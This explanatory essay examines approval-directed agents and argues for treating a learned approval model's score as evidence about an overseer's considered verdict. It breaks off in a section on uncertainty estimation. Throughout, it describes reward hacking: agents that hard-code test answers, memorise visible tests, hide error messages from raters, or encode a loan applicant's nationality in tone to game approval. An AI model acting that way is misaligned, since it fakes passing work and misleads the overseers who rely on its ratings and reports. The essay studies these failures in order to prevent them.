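# Treating a learned approval model as evidence about considered approval rather than as the goal

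## Approval as a goal and approval as evidence

An approval-directed agent is an AI agent that predicts how its overseer (a particular person or group) would rate each action it could take, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed the design in 2014. He offered it as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which is given a goal in the world, such as a profit target, and finds its own means of reaching it.

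Such a design depends entirely on its prediction of approval, which in practice comes from a statistical model that engineers fit to ratings people have already given, usually after a brief look. An action can then score well on the model even though the overseer would reject it after careful thought. Better ratings would help, but no overseer has time to review every action carefully. Other designs therefore treat the score as evidence about the overseer's considered verdict rather than as the goal. The agent tracks how uncertain that verdict remains, and acts cautiously or asks when the uncertainty is large.

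### Christiano's rule

Christiano explains the rule with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website for explanatory writing on mathematics and AI alignment). For each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. Much of the scheme's appeal comes from this, because the hypothetical Hugh can spend longer on a decision than it is worth, examine choices at a very fine grain, and use computers, assistants and hindsight.

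The rating in this rule is *idealized approval*, the rating the overseer would give an action after long, informed and undisturbed consideration. How long and how informed that consideration must be is still unsettled. In one version, Christiano asks only what Hugh would answer after a few hours.

Judging actions demands less of an overseer than judging outcomes. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano imagines an agent that must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the agent knows, not where it actually is. Rating the choice on that basis is enough to steer the agent correctly. However, this approach limits performance, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both Hugh and the agent. In chess, the agent would play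 the moves Hugh thinks are good, which are sometimes wrong.

The rating scale also matters because the agent maximizes its expected rating, which reflects the overseer's attitude to risk only if the overseer has built that attitude into the ratings. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has by far the higher expected rating, so Arthur drives across. Christiano advises Hugh to mark down risky behaviour as such, and also to rate a collapse very badly and excess caution only slightly badly.

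Christiano also saw that Hugh's ratings could be wrong. Hugh may rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that maximizes his approval may find and take that action. Christiano's Arbital essay describes such an action as having reported approval without real approval. His remedy was to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that the agent does not search for actions that exploit Hugh's mistakes if Hugh would disapprove of that search. This works only to the extent that the agent correctly predicts Hugh's disapproval at each internal step, so the same difficulty recurs within those steps.

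### From the considered rating to the predicted one

A human overseer cannot inspect an agent's plans from the inside as it makes them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a blog post that defends Christiano's idea but rejects the training methods he attached to it, estimates that a useful system would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations. A learned model has to stand in for the human, and the post leaves open what happens when that model is wrong.

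The usual substitute is an *approval model*, a learned predictor of approval. Reward models and preference models are the most common kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for tuning chatbots, developers fit such a model to people's ratings or comparisons of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well on it. The ratings in the training data are *quick approval*, the rating an overseer actually gives after a brief look. A model's score can therefore differ from idealized approval because the person may have misjudged the action at a glance, or because the model may mispredict the person's rating.

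Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the abstract rule. He wrote that he would not want to use an agent in a high-stakes situation if it had to learn approval from examples. The later Arbital essay adds that supervised learning allows only a more limited kind of reflection, because someone must do the reflecting before its results can serve as training data. He had in mind interactions of about a week between humans and AI assistants, far longer than a rater's brief look, but he still considered it an open question whether these would leave the human well enough informed.

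Recent studies of rating data suggest that quick ratings can be unreliable. In a choice-blindness experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their stated choices for the opposite ones. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also tested the effect of corrupted preference data by using a reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses. When half the data was corrupted, the picked responses were no better than random ones, but the model's own scores kept rising. An unnoticed swap shows that the rater had no firm preference on that item, but not that an hour's thought would have reversed the choice, and corrupting half the data is a severe test. The rising scores matter more for an approval-directed agent because it would see only those scores.

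One problem with approval ratings is that they can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot responses, received ratings across the entire scale. Averaging over many raters reduces this inconsistency but does not remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one such bias, in which raters who work under sustained strain may come to favour responses that validate the user. Developers normally check a reward model by its agreement with human preferences held out of training, but if those preferences come from the same strained raters, the check cannot reveal the bias. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism and leaves its size to later measurement, but the check would miss any other bias shared by the raters for the same reason. High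 accuracy on held-out ratings shows how well a model predicts quick approval, but does not directly measure idealized approval.

Christiano expected superficial rating to do little harm. If Hugh were apathetic and judged proposals superficially, the agent would behave lackadaisically, and Hugh would soon notice unless he deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. That seems right for an agent that imitates typical well-rated actions. It is less convincing for an agent that compares a great many actions and picks the highest-rated one, because this favours actions that superficial rating overrates. Hugh could also approve of a concealed mistake unintentionally if he were in a hurry.

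### Gaming in a single step

*Gaming* means choosing an action because it scores well with the approval model or the quick rater, even though idealized approval of it is low. It doesn't require any intent to deceive. A program that generates a hundred candidate actions and keeps the one with the highest score games its approval model whenever that action is bad and its score is inflated. *Search pressure* is how hard the program searches or trains for high scores, for instance how many candidates it compares. More search pressure gives the program more chances to find a bad action with an inflated score.

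Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term "reward hacking." *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking by the number of steps involved. In a single-step hack, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

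Multi-step hacks arise because ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its rewards over a whole task. Training can then reinforce an early action that earns nothing by itself but prepares a later payoff. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards from the objective:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

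Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act for the long run, but it relies on the overseer's judgment of what will help later rather than on the rewards from later steps.

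In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first step earns reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then trivial code that passed them. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on high-quality held-out tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the held-out tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial, though both methods used the same prompt.

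MONA works only if the overseer gives approval without observing what the action led to. In a second experiment, on loan applications, the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen copy of a decision-making model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, where the frozen model could detect it, and the multi-step hack returned. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer. This means MONA excludes feedback from results that might have corrected a mistaken approval, so it relies more on the judgment behind $r^{A}$ than ordinary training does.

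A MONA agent could still game that judgment. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it would score higher by setting that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causal influences to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, but still has one to control the reward and the approval for its current action. They point out that the agent could gain by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. In the test-writing task, it could skip the easy tests and, at the second step, write code that checks for the expected test cases and hard-codes the expected output for each.

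Their practical answer is that a single step is often easier to check than the result of a long task, because there are fewer possible actions than sequences of actions, an early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no human has seen. They therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that designers can evaluate accurately. This is a persuasive reason to prefer short-sighted training where nobody trusts the outcome measure. They don't estimate how often a single action will fool a quick rater, and they grant that very long or consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step hacking more likely.

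In MONA, a learned model can supply $r^{A}$ instead of a human. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tries learned approval in a small gridworld from the original paper. When approval is learned, the agent can also exploit the approval model's mistakes in one step.

### A failing test

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that returns the number of days in a given month. The program fails one test because it returns 28 for February 2024 instead of 29. The agent has two candidate patches, and both make the test pass. One is a plain fix that adds the missing leap-year rule and changes several lines. The other is a single neat branch that returns 29 if the month is February and the year is 2024. The approval model scores the plain fix 7 and the neat patch 9. A careful reviewer would try February 2028, find that the neat patch still returns 28, and favour the plain fix.

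The 9 could have more than one cause. The people who rated earlier patches may have liked short, tidy changes that made a failing test pass, and the model may have learned their taste accurately. Or the action may be *off-distribution*, meaning that the training data held hardly any patches like it, and the model may have extrapolated badly. In that case even a quick rater might have given the patch less than 9. More quick ratings of similar patches would fix the bad extrapolation but would not change the raters' taste. Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between overfitting, where a system fails to generalize, and reward hacking, which can happen even when generalization is perfect.

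Patches like the neat one are common enough to have names. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, describes "input special-casing", in which chains of "if" statements check for the exact inputs used in the tests. It recommends changing the input slightly to expose this, much as the careful reviewer does with 2028. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies the same behaviour as visible-test overfitting. *SpecBench* (2026) had coding agents build software against visible tests of individual features, then ran held-out tests that combined the features. The gap between the two pass rates grew with task complexity, and some agents had memorized the visible tests in lookup tables instead of implementing anything. These agents were trying to pass tests, and no learned approval model was involved. The results therefore make the neat patch a realistic candidate but are little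 evidence of how often an approval model would prefer it. The scores of 7 and 9 are invented for illustration.

### What uncertainty can change

If the score is the goal, the agent chooses the neat patch because 9 is higher than 7. An agent that treats the score as evidence considers it along with other facts about the patch, such as a year in the code that was copied from the test, and estimates what a careful reviewer would conclude.

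Christiano left this part of the reasoning largely open. In the later Arbital essay, he wrote that a reasoner should be able to recognize that its own reasoning may be flawed and act conservatively as a result, but approval-direction explains little about how to do this and leaves the problem to the overseer. He called what was missing "responsible self-doubt".

Doubt about the scores does not by itself change the agent's choice. If the agent believes each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, its expected rating for the neat patch is still 9, and an agent that maximizes expected approval still submits it. Uncertainty changes the choice when it leads the agent to correct its estimate, act more cautiously, or ask.

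Correcting the estimate changes the expected rating itself. To do this, the agent needs an *observation model*, which describes how quick approval arises from idealized approval plus the rater's errors. If the model includes a tendency to overrate tidy patches that pass the visible test, a high score for such a patch is weaker evidence of quality than the same score for an ordinary fix. The agent combines the model with the available ratings to get a *posterior*, a probability distribution over idealized approval given those ratings. The ordinary fix may then have higher expected idealized approval, in which case an agent with no aversion to risk would choose it.

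A cautious agent may choose differently even when the neat patch still has the higher expected rating. Under *pessimism*, the agent scores an uncertain action below its expected approval, so a patch with a wide range of possible verdicts is marked down more than one with a narrow range. The most important uncertainty here is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would reduce, unlike noise in the ratings or disagreement between people. A common way to detect it is to train several approval models separately, as an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement about an action as a sign of uncertainty. This method can miss a *shared error*. If every model learned from raters who like tidy patches, all of them may give the neat patch about 9, and the agent would take their agreement as a sign of low uncertainty.

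The agent can also *query* the overseer or a better evaluator for a verdict before it acts, or *defer*, leaving the choice to the overseer or a trusted fallback policy. Christiano had a modest version of this in mind from the start. For a program that had to pick one of two methods at each step of an optimization, he suggested training a model on his own choices to decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more data. In his first Arbital essay, he goes further for high-stakes cases, arguing that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also seek guidance when it is wrong about Hugh but believes it is right.

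## Stating what the ratings are evidence of

Before an agent can use a score as evidence, its designer has to say what the score is evidence of. The designer has to choose a target, which is the particular careful verdict that counts as idealized approval, and an observation model, which links that verdict to the score the agent sees. Quick ratings alone can't determine either choice, but a well-chosen sample of careful ratings helps a great deal with the observation model.

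### Choosing the target

In Christiano's essay on Arbital, the careful verdict could be Hugh's rating after a few hours' thought, after far longer reflection, or with the help of computers and assistants.

Christiano worries that long reflection, though it should remove more mistakes, would also change the overseer. Someone who thinks for a very long time, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, may come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. His rating would then be thoroughly considered, but the Hugh who commissioned the agent might not recognize it as his own. Christiano thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions carries much less of this risk. It is easier to predict because it is close to ordinary life, and it leaves less time for completely unexpected lines of thought.

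An assisted overseer can catch mistakes they would miss in a few hours of unaided work. Suppose the plain fix from the February example only checked whether the year is divisible by four. A reviewer might accept that after an hour's thought, but a reviewer with a script that compares every month up to the year 2400 with a standard calendar would find that the fix wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. Christiano would strengthen the overseer gradually, because small changes are more predictable and people can use their existing assistants to help with the next change.

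People can also obtain a verdict reached in a few hours. A company can pay reviewers to spend an afternoon on a batch of patches and compare their verdicts with the model's scores. Nobody can collect verdicts reached after a thousand years of reflection, so no data could show whether an agent predicts them well. This is a strong reason to train a learned approval model on verdicts reached in a few hours, with or without tools, even though they will miss whatever takes longer to notice.

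If the designer does not state the target, the training data determines it. In Christiano's version for learning from examples, Arthur predicts whatever rating Hugh will enter, if he enters one. Christiano points out that someone other than Hugh might enter the ratings, and Arthur's behaviour could change as soon as Arthur expected this. A usable definition therefore names the rater and states what time, knowledge and tools the rater has.

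### Putting the stakes into the rating

The rating scale also has to suit what the rater knows. In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse, while Arthur knows only that the chance is 1%. With all-or-nothing ratings, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01. These ratings record which action is better but not by how much, so a fatal mistake lowers Arthur's rating no more than a wasted trip does.

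Now suppose Hugh gives a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and staying put 0.995. Staying put now has a higher expected rating than crossing, which has 0.99. Many rating forms are too coarse to record this. Suppose the form allows only whole numbers from 1 to 10, and Hugh gives a collapse 1 and a safe crossing 10. To rate staying put below a safe crossing, he can give it at most 9. Crossing has an expected rating of 9.91, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh could avoid the problem by judging the decision to cross on what Arthur knew at the time and marking it down as reckless. Careful raters with hindsight therefore need either a scale that can express the size of a loss or an instruction to set the hindsight aside.

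Comparisons, which are common in RLHF, raise the same difficulty in another form. The standard model assumes that a rater chooses outcome $s$ over outcome $s'$ with probability

$$P(s \succ s')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $G$ is the value of each outcome to the rater and $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, recall an earlier result that these choice probabilities determine $G$ up to an added constant, provided raters see everything that happened. The size of a difference thus shows up in how often raters choose the worse option. In practice, this works poorly for large differences. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 5 units gives 99.3% agreement and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so it would take a very large number of comparisons to tell a bad outcome from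 a catastrophic one.

### A reward function as an observation

The idea of keeping the true objective uncertain and learning about it from evidence is older than approval models. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each a complete account of what is worth having, instead of a single one. As LessWrong's *Value learning*, an article on a forum about AI and rationality, summarizes the proposal, the agent weights every candidate by its probability given what has happened so far. If $yx_m$ is the record of the agent's actions and observations, the agent values that record at

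$$\sum_{U} P(U\mid yx_m)\,U(yx_m)$$

The agent learns about values only through $P(U\mid yx_m)$. Dewey's formula has a place for an observation model but does not provide one, so the designer has to supply $P$. If $P$ is defined so that a quick rating counts as the literal truth, the agent is back to maximizing the score. If ratings never change $P$, the agent learns nothing from them.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, provide one for a special case, in which an engineer writes a reward function by hand. Their engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has tested it only on grass and dirt and has not thought about lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally and later meets lava, it may drive straight in. They propose that the robot should treat what she wrote as an observation about what she wanted,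 made with a particular training environment in mind. A reward function is a likely thing for her to write to the extent that it produces behaviour she truly values in that environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote (the proxy), $w^{*}$ is the list that would express what she wants, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and $\pi$ is the robot's expected behaviour under the proxy. The number $\beta$ now expresses how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over what she wants:

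$$P(w=w^{*}\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)\,d\tilde w$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count the robot would produce in training under the proxy, and $P(w)$ is the prior. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up how well every other proxy Alice might have written would have done by the standard $w$. It is expensive to compute, because each alternative requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. They either sample a limited set of alternatives or treat the proxy as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good driving and infer the reward from those.

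The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero under every proxy, and changing the lava weight in $w$ changes neither the formula's numerator nor $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior, whatever lava weight Alice put in the proxy.

A variation models reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. The likelihood therefore depends only on the sum of the weights on matching readings, so the robot cannot tell which sensor Alice's reward should follow. In the test environment, some lava squares register as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that takes the reward literally may go to such a square, while one that plans cautiously with the posterior prefers a target that both sensors agree on.

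In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the harder conditions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50-dimensional sensor readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy assigned +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted it by linear regression to 1,000 samples of those three terrains. In another, they trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned the rewards according to its output. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

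Robots that used the posterior touched lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, although they also needed a risk-averse planning rule to act on their uncertainty. The regression results were close to those in the simpler maps. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, because a route passes many squares and the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

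### From a designed reward to a learned one

The central idea of inverse reward design also applies to approval models, with the collection of rated actions in place of Alice's training environment. A score is evidence only about the differences between actions in that collection. If every rated patch that passed its test also worked on other inputs, the ratings could not show which of the two properties reviewers cared about. A patch that passes its test but fails on other inputs is then like a square on which the sensors disagree.

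The likelihood is harder to apply to approval models. It assumes that Alice picked her reward function because it would lead to good behaviour, but a training procedure sets an approval model's parameters to predict ratings, and developers usually check the result against more ratings. The assumption fits better when developers train an agent against each of several approval models, watch how the agents behave, and keep the model that led to the best behaviour. Their choice is then evidence of what they want, at least in the situations they watched.

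A learned score also contains two separate errors. If $V$ is the idealized approval of an action, $Q$ is its quick approval and $S$ is the approval model's score, then

$$S = V + (Q-V) + (S-Q)$$

The first bracket is the rater's error, and the second is the model's. The regression condition in the lava experiment resembles an approval model more than the other conditions do, because a fitting procedure set its weights. However, the procedure fitted them to the intended values of grass, dirt and target, so the 1,000 examples contained no rater error. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can recognize bad extrapolation, which is the second bracket, and provides little evidence about rater error.

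Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that their error model is simple. It implicitly treats the designer's mistakes as independent, and they leave systematic errors to later work. Systematic errors are probably more serious in ratings, since a search for high scores will find any type of action that raters consistently overrate.

### The two patches again

A simple observation model is enough to change the agent's choice in the February example. Let the idealized approval $V$ of a patch have a normal prior with mean 5 and variance 4, and let the quick score be $S=V+E$, where the combined error $E$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The agent then has

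$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=5+k\,(s-5),\qquad \operatorname{Var}[V\mid S=s]=4(1-k),\qquad k=\frac{4}{4+\sigma^{2}}$$

The number $k$ is the weight the agent gives to the score. It is close to 1 when the error is small and close to 0 when the error is large.

Suppose the error variance is 1 for ordinary fixes, which reviewers judge well at a glance, and 12 for patches that contain a value copied from the test. These numbers, like the scores, are invented for illustration.

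| Patch | Score | Error variance | Weight $k$ | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix | 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Neat patch | 9 | 12 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Neat patch, error variance wrongly taken as 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

With the right error variances, the agent expects more approval for the plain fix (6.6) than for the neat patch (6.0). It chooses the plain fix because it still maximizes expected approval, not because it has become cautious. If it wrongly assumes that reviewers judge both kinds of patch equally well, it expects approval of 8.2 for the neat patch and submits it, with a posterior variance that makes the mistake look safe. The ranking changes when the error variance for the neat patch passes 6, so the designer needs only a rough value for it.

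The problem can also be described as a bias instead of extra variance. Reviewers might overrate such patches by a fairly constant amount $b$, with an error variance of only 1 around that amount. The posterior mean for the neat patch is then $8.2-0.8b$, which falls below 6.6 once $b$ exceeds 2. The two descriptions lead to the same choice for high scores, but they give different estimates for low ones. If a test-copying patch scores 3, the model with variance 12 raises the estimate to 4.5 because the score is unreliable. A model with $b=3$ lowers it to 1 because the patch scored badly despite being overrated. The second estimate is more sensible if reviewers really do favor neatness.

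The observation model also has to represent whether reviewers share errors. Suppose ten reviewers give the neat patch an average rating of 9. If their errors were independent, the variance of the average error would be 1.2 rather than 12, and the posterior mean would rise to about 8.1. If all ten like the patch for the same bad reason, the other nine ratings add almost no information, and the posterior mean should stay near 6.0.

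### What quick ratings cannot reveal

The error variance of 12 changed the agent's choice, so it matters where that number comes from. It cannot be estimated from quick ratings alone. Suppose a thousand quick ratings of test-copying patches average 9. After careful thought, the reviewers might still give 9, or they might give 4 because they overrate such patches by 5 at a glance. Another thousand quick ratings would not help distinguish between these explanations.

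Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result that a person's behaviour alone rules out no hypothesis about what they want. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour $\pi$ perfectly looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function fits when paired with the planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. They add, from earlier work on corrupted rewards, that whatever an agent does in this state of ignorance, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

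Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't solve this by preferring simple explanations, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and never errs. If a sensible pair fits, so does an about equally simple pair with both parts reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it in exactly the way that produces the same behavior.

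In ratings, the person who never errs corresponds to a rater whose quick approval always equals idealized approval. An agent assumes this when it treats the score as the goal. This assumption is simple and fits the data perfectly, while an account of which patches reviewers overrate, and by how much, takes many more details to state. Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is informal. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and they offer only qualitative reasons for thinking that sensible accounts of human bias are complicated. The first theorem doesn't depend on either point.

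They conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot justify. The choice of target can be one. If a designer stipulates that a reviewer's verdict after three hours counts as idealized approval, somebody can collect that verdict and measure the errors in quick ratings against it. The theorem still applies to whether the three-hour verdict reflects what the reviewer really values. If the target is instead approval after long reflection, the designer has no verdict to measure quick ratings against, so the difficulty remains in full.

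A more capable approval model does not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses how to train an AI system to report what it believes when the evaluator can be wrong. According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent predicts the evaluation, mistakes included, instead of answering honestly. An approval model trained on quick ratings is already explicitly trained to predict the evaluation, so better training makes it better at predicting reviewers' taste for neat patches. According to another theorem, even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from an honest one. Careful labels on easy cases may therefore not be enough.

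### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a designer knows what causes some rating errors, they can build that cause into the observation model. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what an agent did. In one example, an agent installs graphics software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. A rater who sees no message may think that the agent never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks the second explanation is unlikely enough, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors.

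Ordinary RLHF goes wrong here because it assumes that raters see everything, so it learns how good events look instead of how good they are. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent misled in this way must make raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate a truly optimal agent, give up real value to stop them underestimating it, or both. For example, an agent gives up value in this way when it fills the log with detail the user does not want.

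They then ask how much would improve if the learning system knew what raters believe. Let $B$ be a table that gives, for each thing a rater might see, the probabilities the rater assigns to what really happened. The rater's choices now depend on expected value under those beliefs:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,((B\cdot G)(o)-(B\cdot G)(o'))\big)$$

Even with unlimited comparisons and the correct $B$, the system can recover $G$ only up to a constant and any change in value that $B$ averages to zero. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the system can learn only an average value for the two cases from raters' choices. A value function that gives an enormous reward to success with hidden errors fits the data perfectly as long as its value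 for success with error messages left on is low enough to keep the average the same.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters in four settings where ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal policy. A learning system that knew the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three of them. In two of those three, the agent had to install a code library that logs nothing when installation succeeds. When raters took an empty log as a sign of success, ordinary RLHF led the agent to skip the installation, and when they distrusted an empty log, it led the agent to produce long logs. The belief-aware system installed the library both times. In the setting where it failed, ambiguity remained and it continued to hide errors. It also succeeded once despite remaining ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

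These are very small problems, and the system was given the raters' beliefs rather than having to infer them. A further theorem eases the second concern by showing that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Where ambiguity remains, knowing the beliefs is not enough, and some value functions that fit the ratings can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

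Listing a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features. A rater values certain features of an action and rates it according to how strongly they believe each one is present. If the designer knows those beliefs, they can apply the feedback to the action the rater thought they saw. When a rater praises a robot hand for grasping a ball, but the hand was only in front of it, the system should learn that grasping is good.

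In their framework, the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs vary enough. Suppose quick reviewers assume that any patch that passes the visible test also works for other years. From their ratings, the designer can infer only the combined value of these two features, so the neat patch, which passes the test but doesn't work for other years, could still be worth almost anything. If some reviewers see patches whose descriptions say they work only for 2024, the designer can infer the value of passing the test alone, and subtract it from the combined value to get the value of working for other years. This method works even if the reviewers are wrong about most patches, provided the designer knows what they believed.

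Knowing this is the hard part. Lang and Forré show that a designer does not need the exact features a rater uses, only a model flexible enough to represent them. They suggest adapting large pretrained AI models but offer no experiments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) reports a human study of a different belief, how capable raters think the agent is. This belief significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change it. Stated preferences therefore depend partly on what raters have heard about the system, which an observation model would also have to include.

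### Rating a sample twice

Measuring the errors directly is more practical than modelling every cause of them. The designer takes a sample of actions, collects a quick rating of each, and then has someone rate the same actions carefully, under the conditions that define the target. For each type of action, the average difference between quick and careful ratings estimates the bias, and the spread of the differences estimates the error variance. The designer can compare the approval model's scores with the careful ratings in the same way, which covers both brackets in the equation for $S$.

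A modest sample can be enough for a choice like the one between the patches. If the true error variance for test-copying patches is 12 and the errors are normal, 30 pairs of ratings would estimate it with a standard error of about 3. That is usually precise enough to show that the variance is above 6, the value at which the ranking changes. Careful raters also disagree with themselves and each other, so some of the measured variance comes from them, and repeating a few careful ratings would show how much.

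Lang and colleagues mention mixing costly full evaluations with cheap partial ones as an alternative to modelling beliefs. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tests such mixtures for training language models on yes-or-no classification tasks. It finds that many cheap labels work best at some budgets and a few good ones at others. In a range between these budgets, using both gives higher accuracy at lower cost than either alone. The experiments measure classifier accuracy, not the size of raters' errors, but they suggest that a designer can combine the two kinds of label.

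Correcting the average error is much easier than learning about individual actions. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models acting as judges with ratings from human workers. Recalibration on the workers' ratings reduced the average bias to at most 0.003, but the best judge still explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. A constant that ignored the judge removed the average bias about as well. In the model used for the patches, the share of variance explained equals the weight $k$, so a $k$ of 0.085 would move the estimate for a patch with a score of 9 from 5 to only 5.34. Individual workers' ratings are noisy, so the judges may track underlying quality better than the 8.5% suggests. Still, a designer who checks only the average could conclude that an almost uninformative score was well calibrated.

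The choice of sample matters at least as much as its size. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns a language model's judgments into probabilities that an answer is correct, using two calibration parameters fitted to a small labelled set. The method needed only about 100 labels to reach its best quality. But when the researchers trained a model against these probabilities, the judge became overconfident about the trained model's answers, giving them an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The calibration worked on ordinary answers but did not hold for the ones that training produced. The sample of actions to be rated twice should therefore include those the agent's own search ranks highest, and the designer needs to draw a new sample whenever the agent or its search changes.

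## Getting an uncertainty estimate from an approval model

In the February example, the designer supplied the error variances, and the approval model supplied only the scores, 7 and 9. A standard approval model outputs one number for each action and doesn't indicate how much data supports it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, explain that many settings of a model's parameters usually fit a finite set of ratings about equally well but disagree about new actions. Training keeps only one of these settings, so nobody sees what the others would have predicted.

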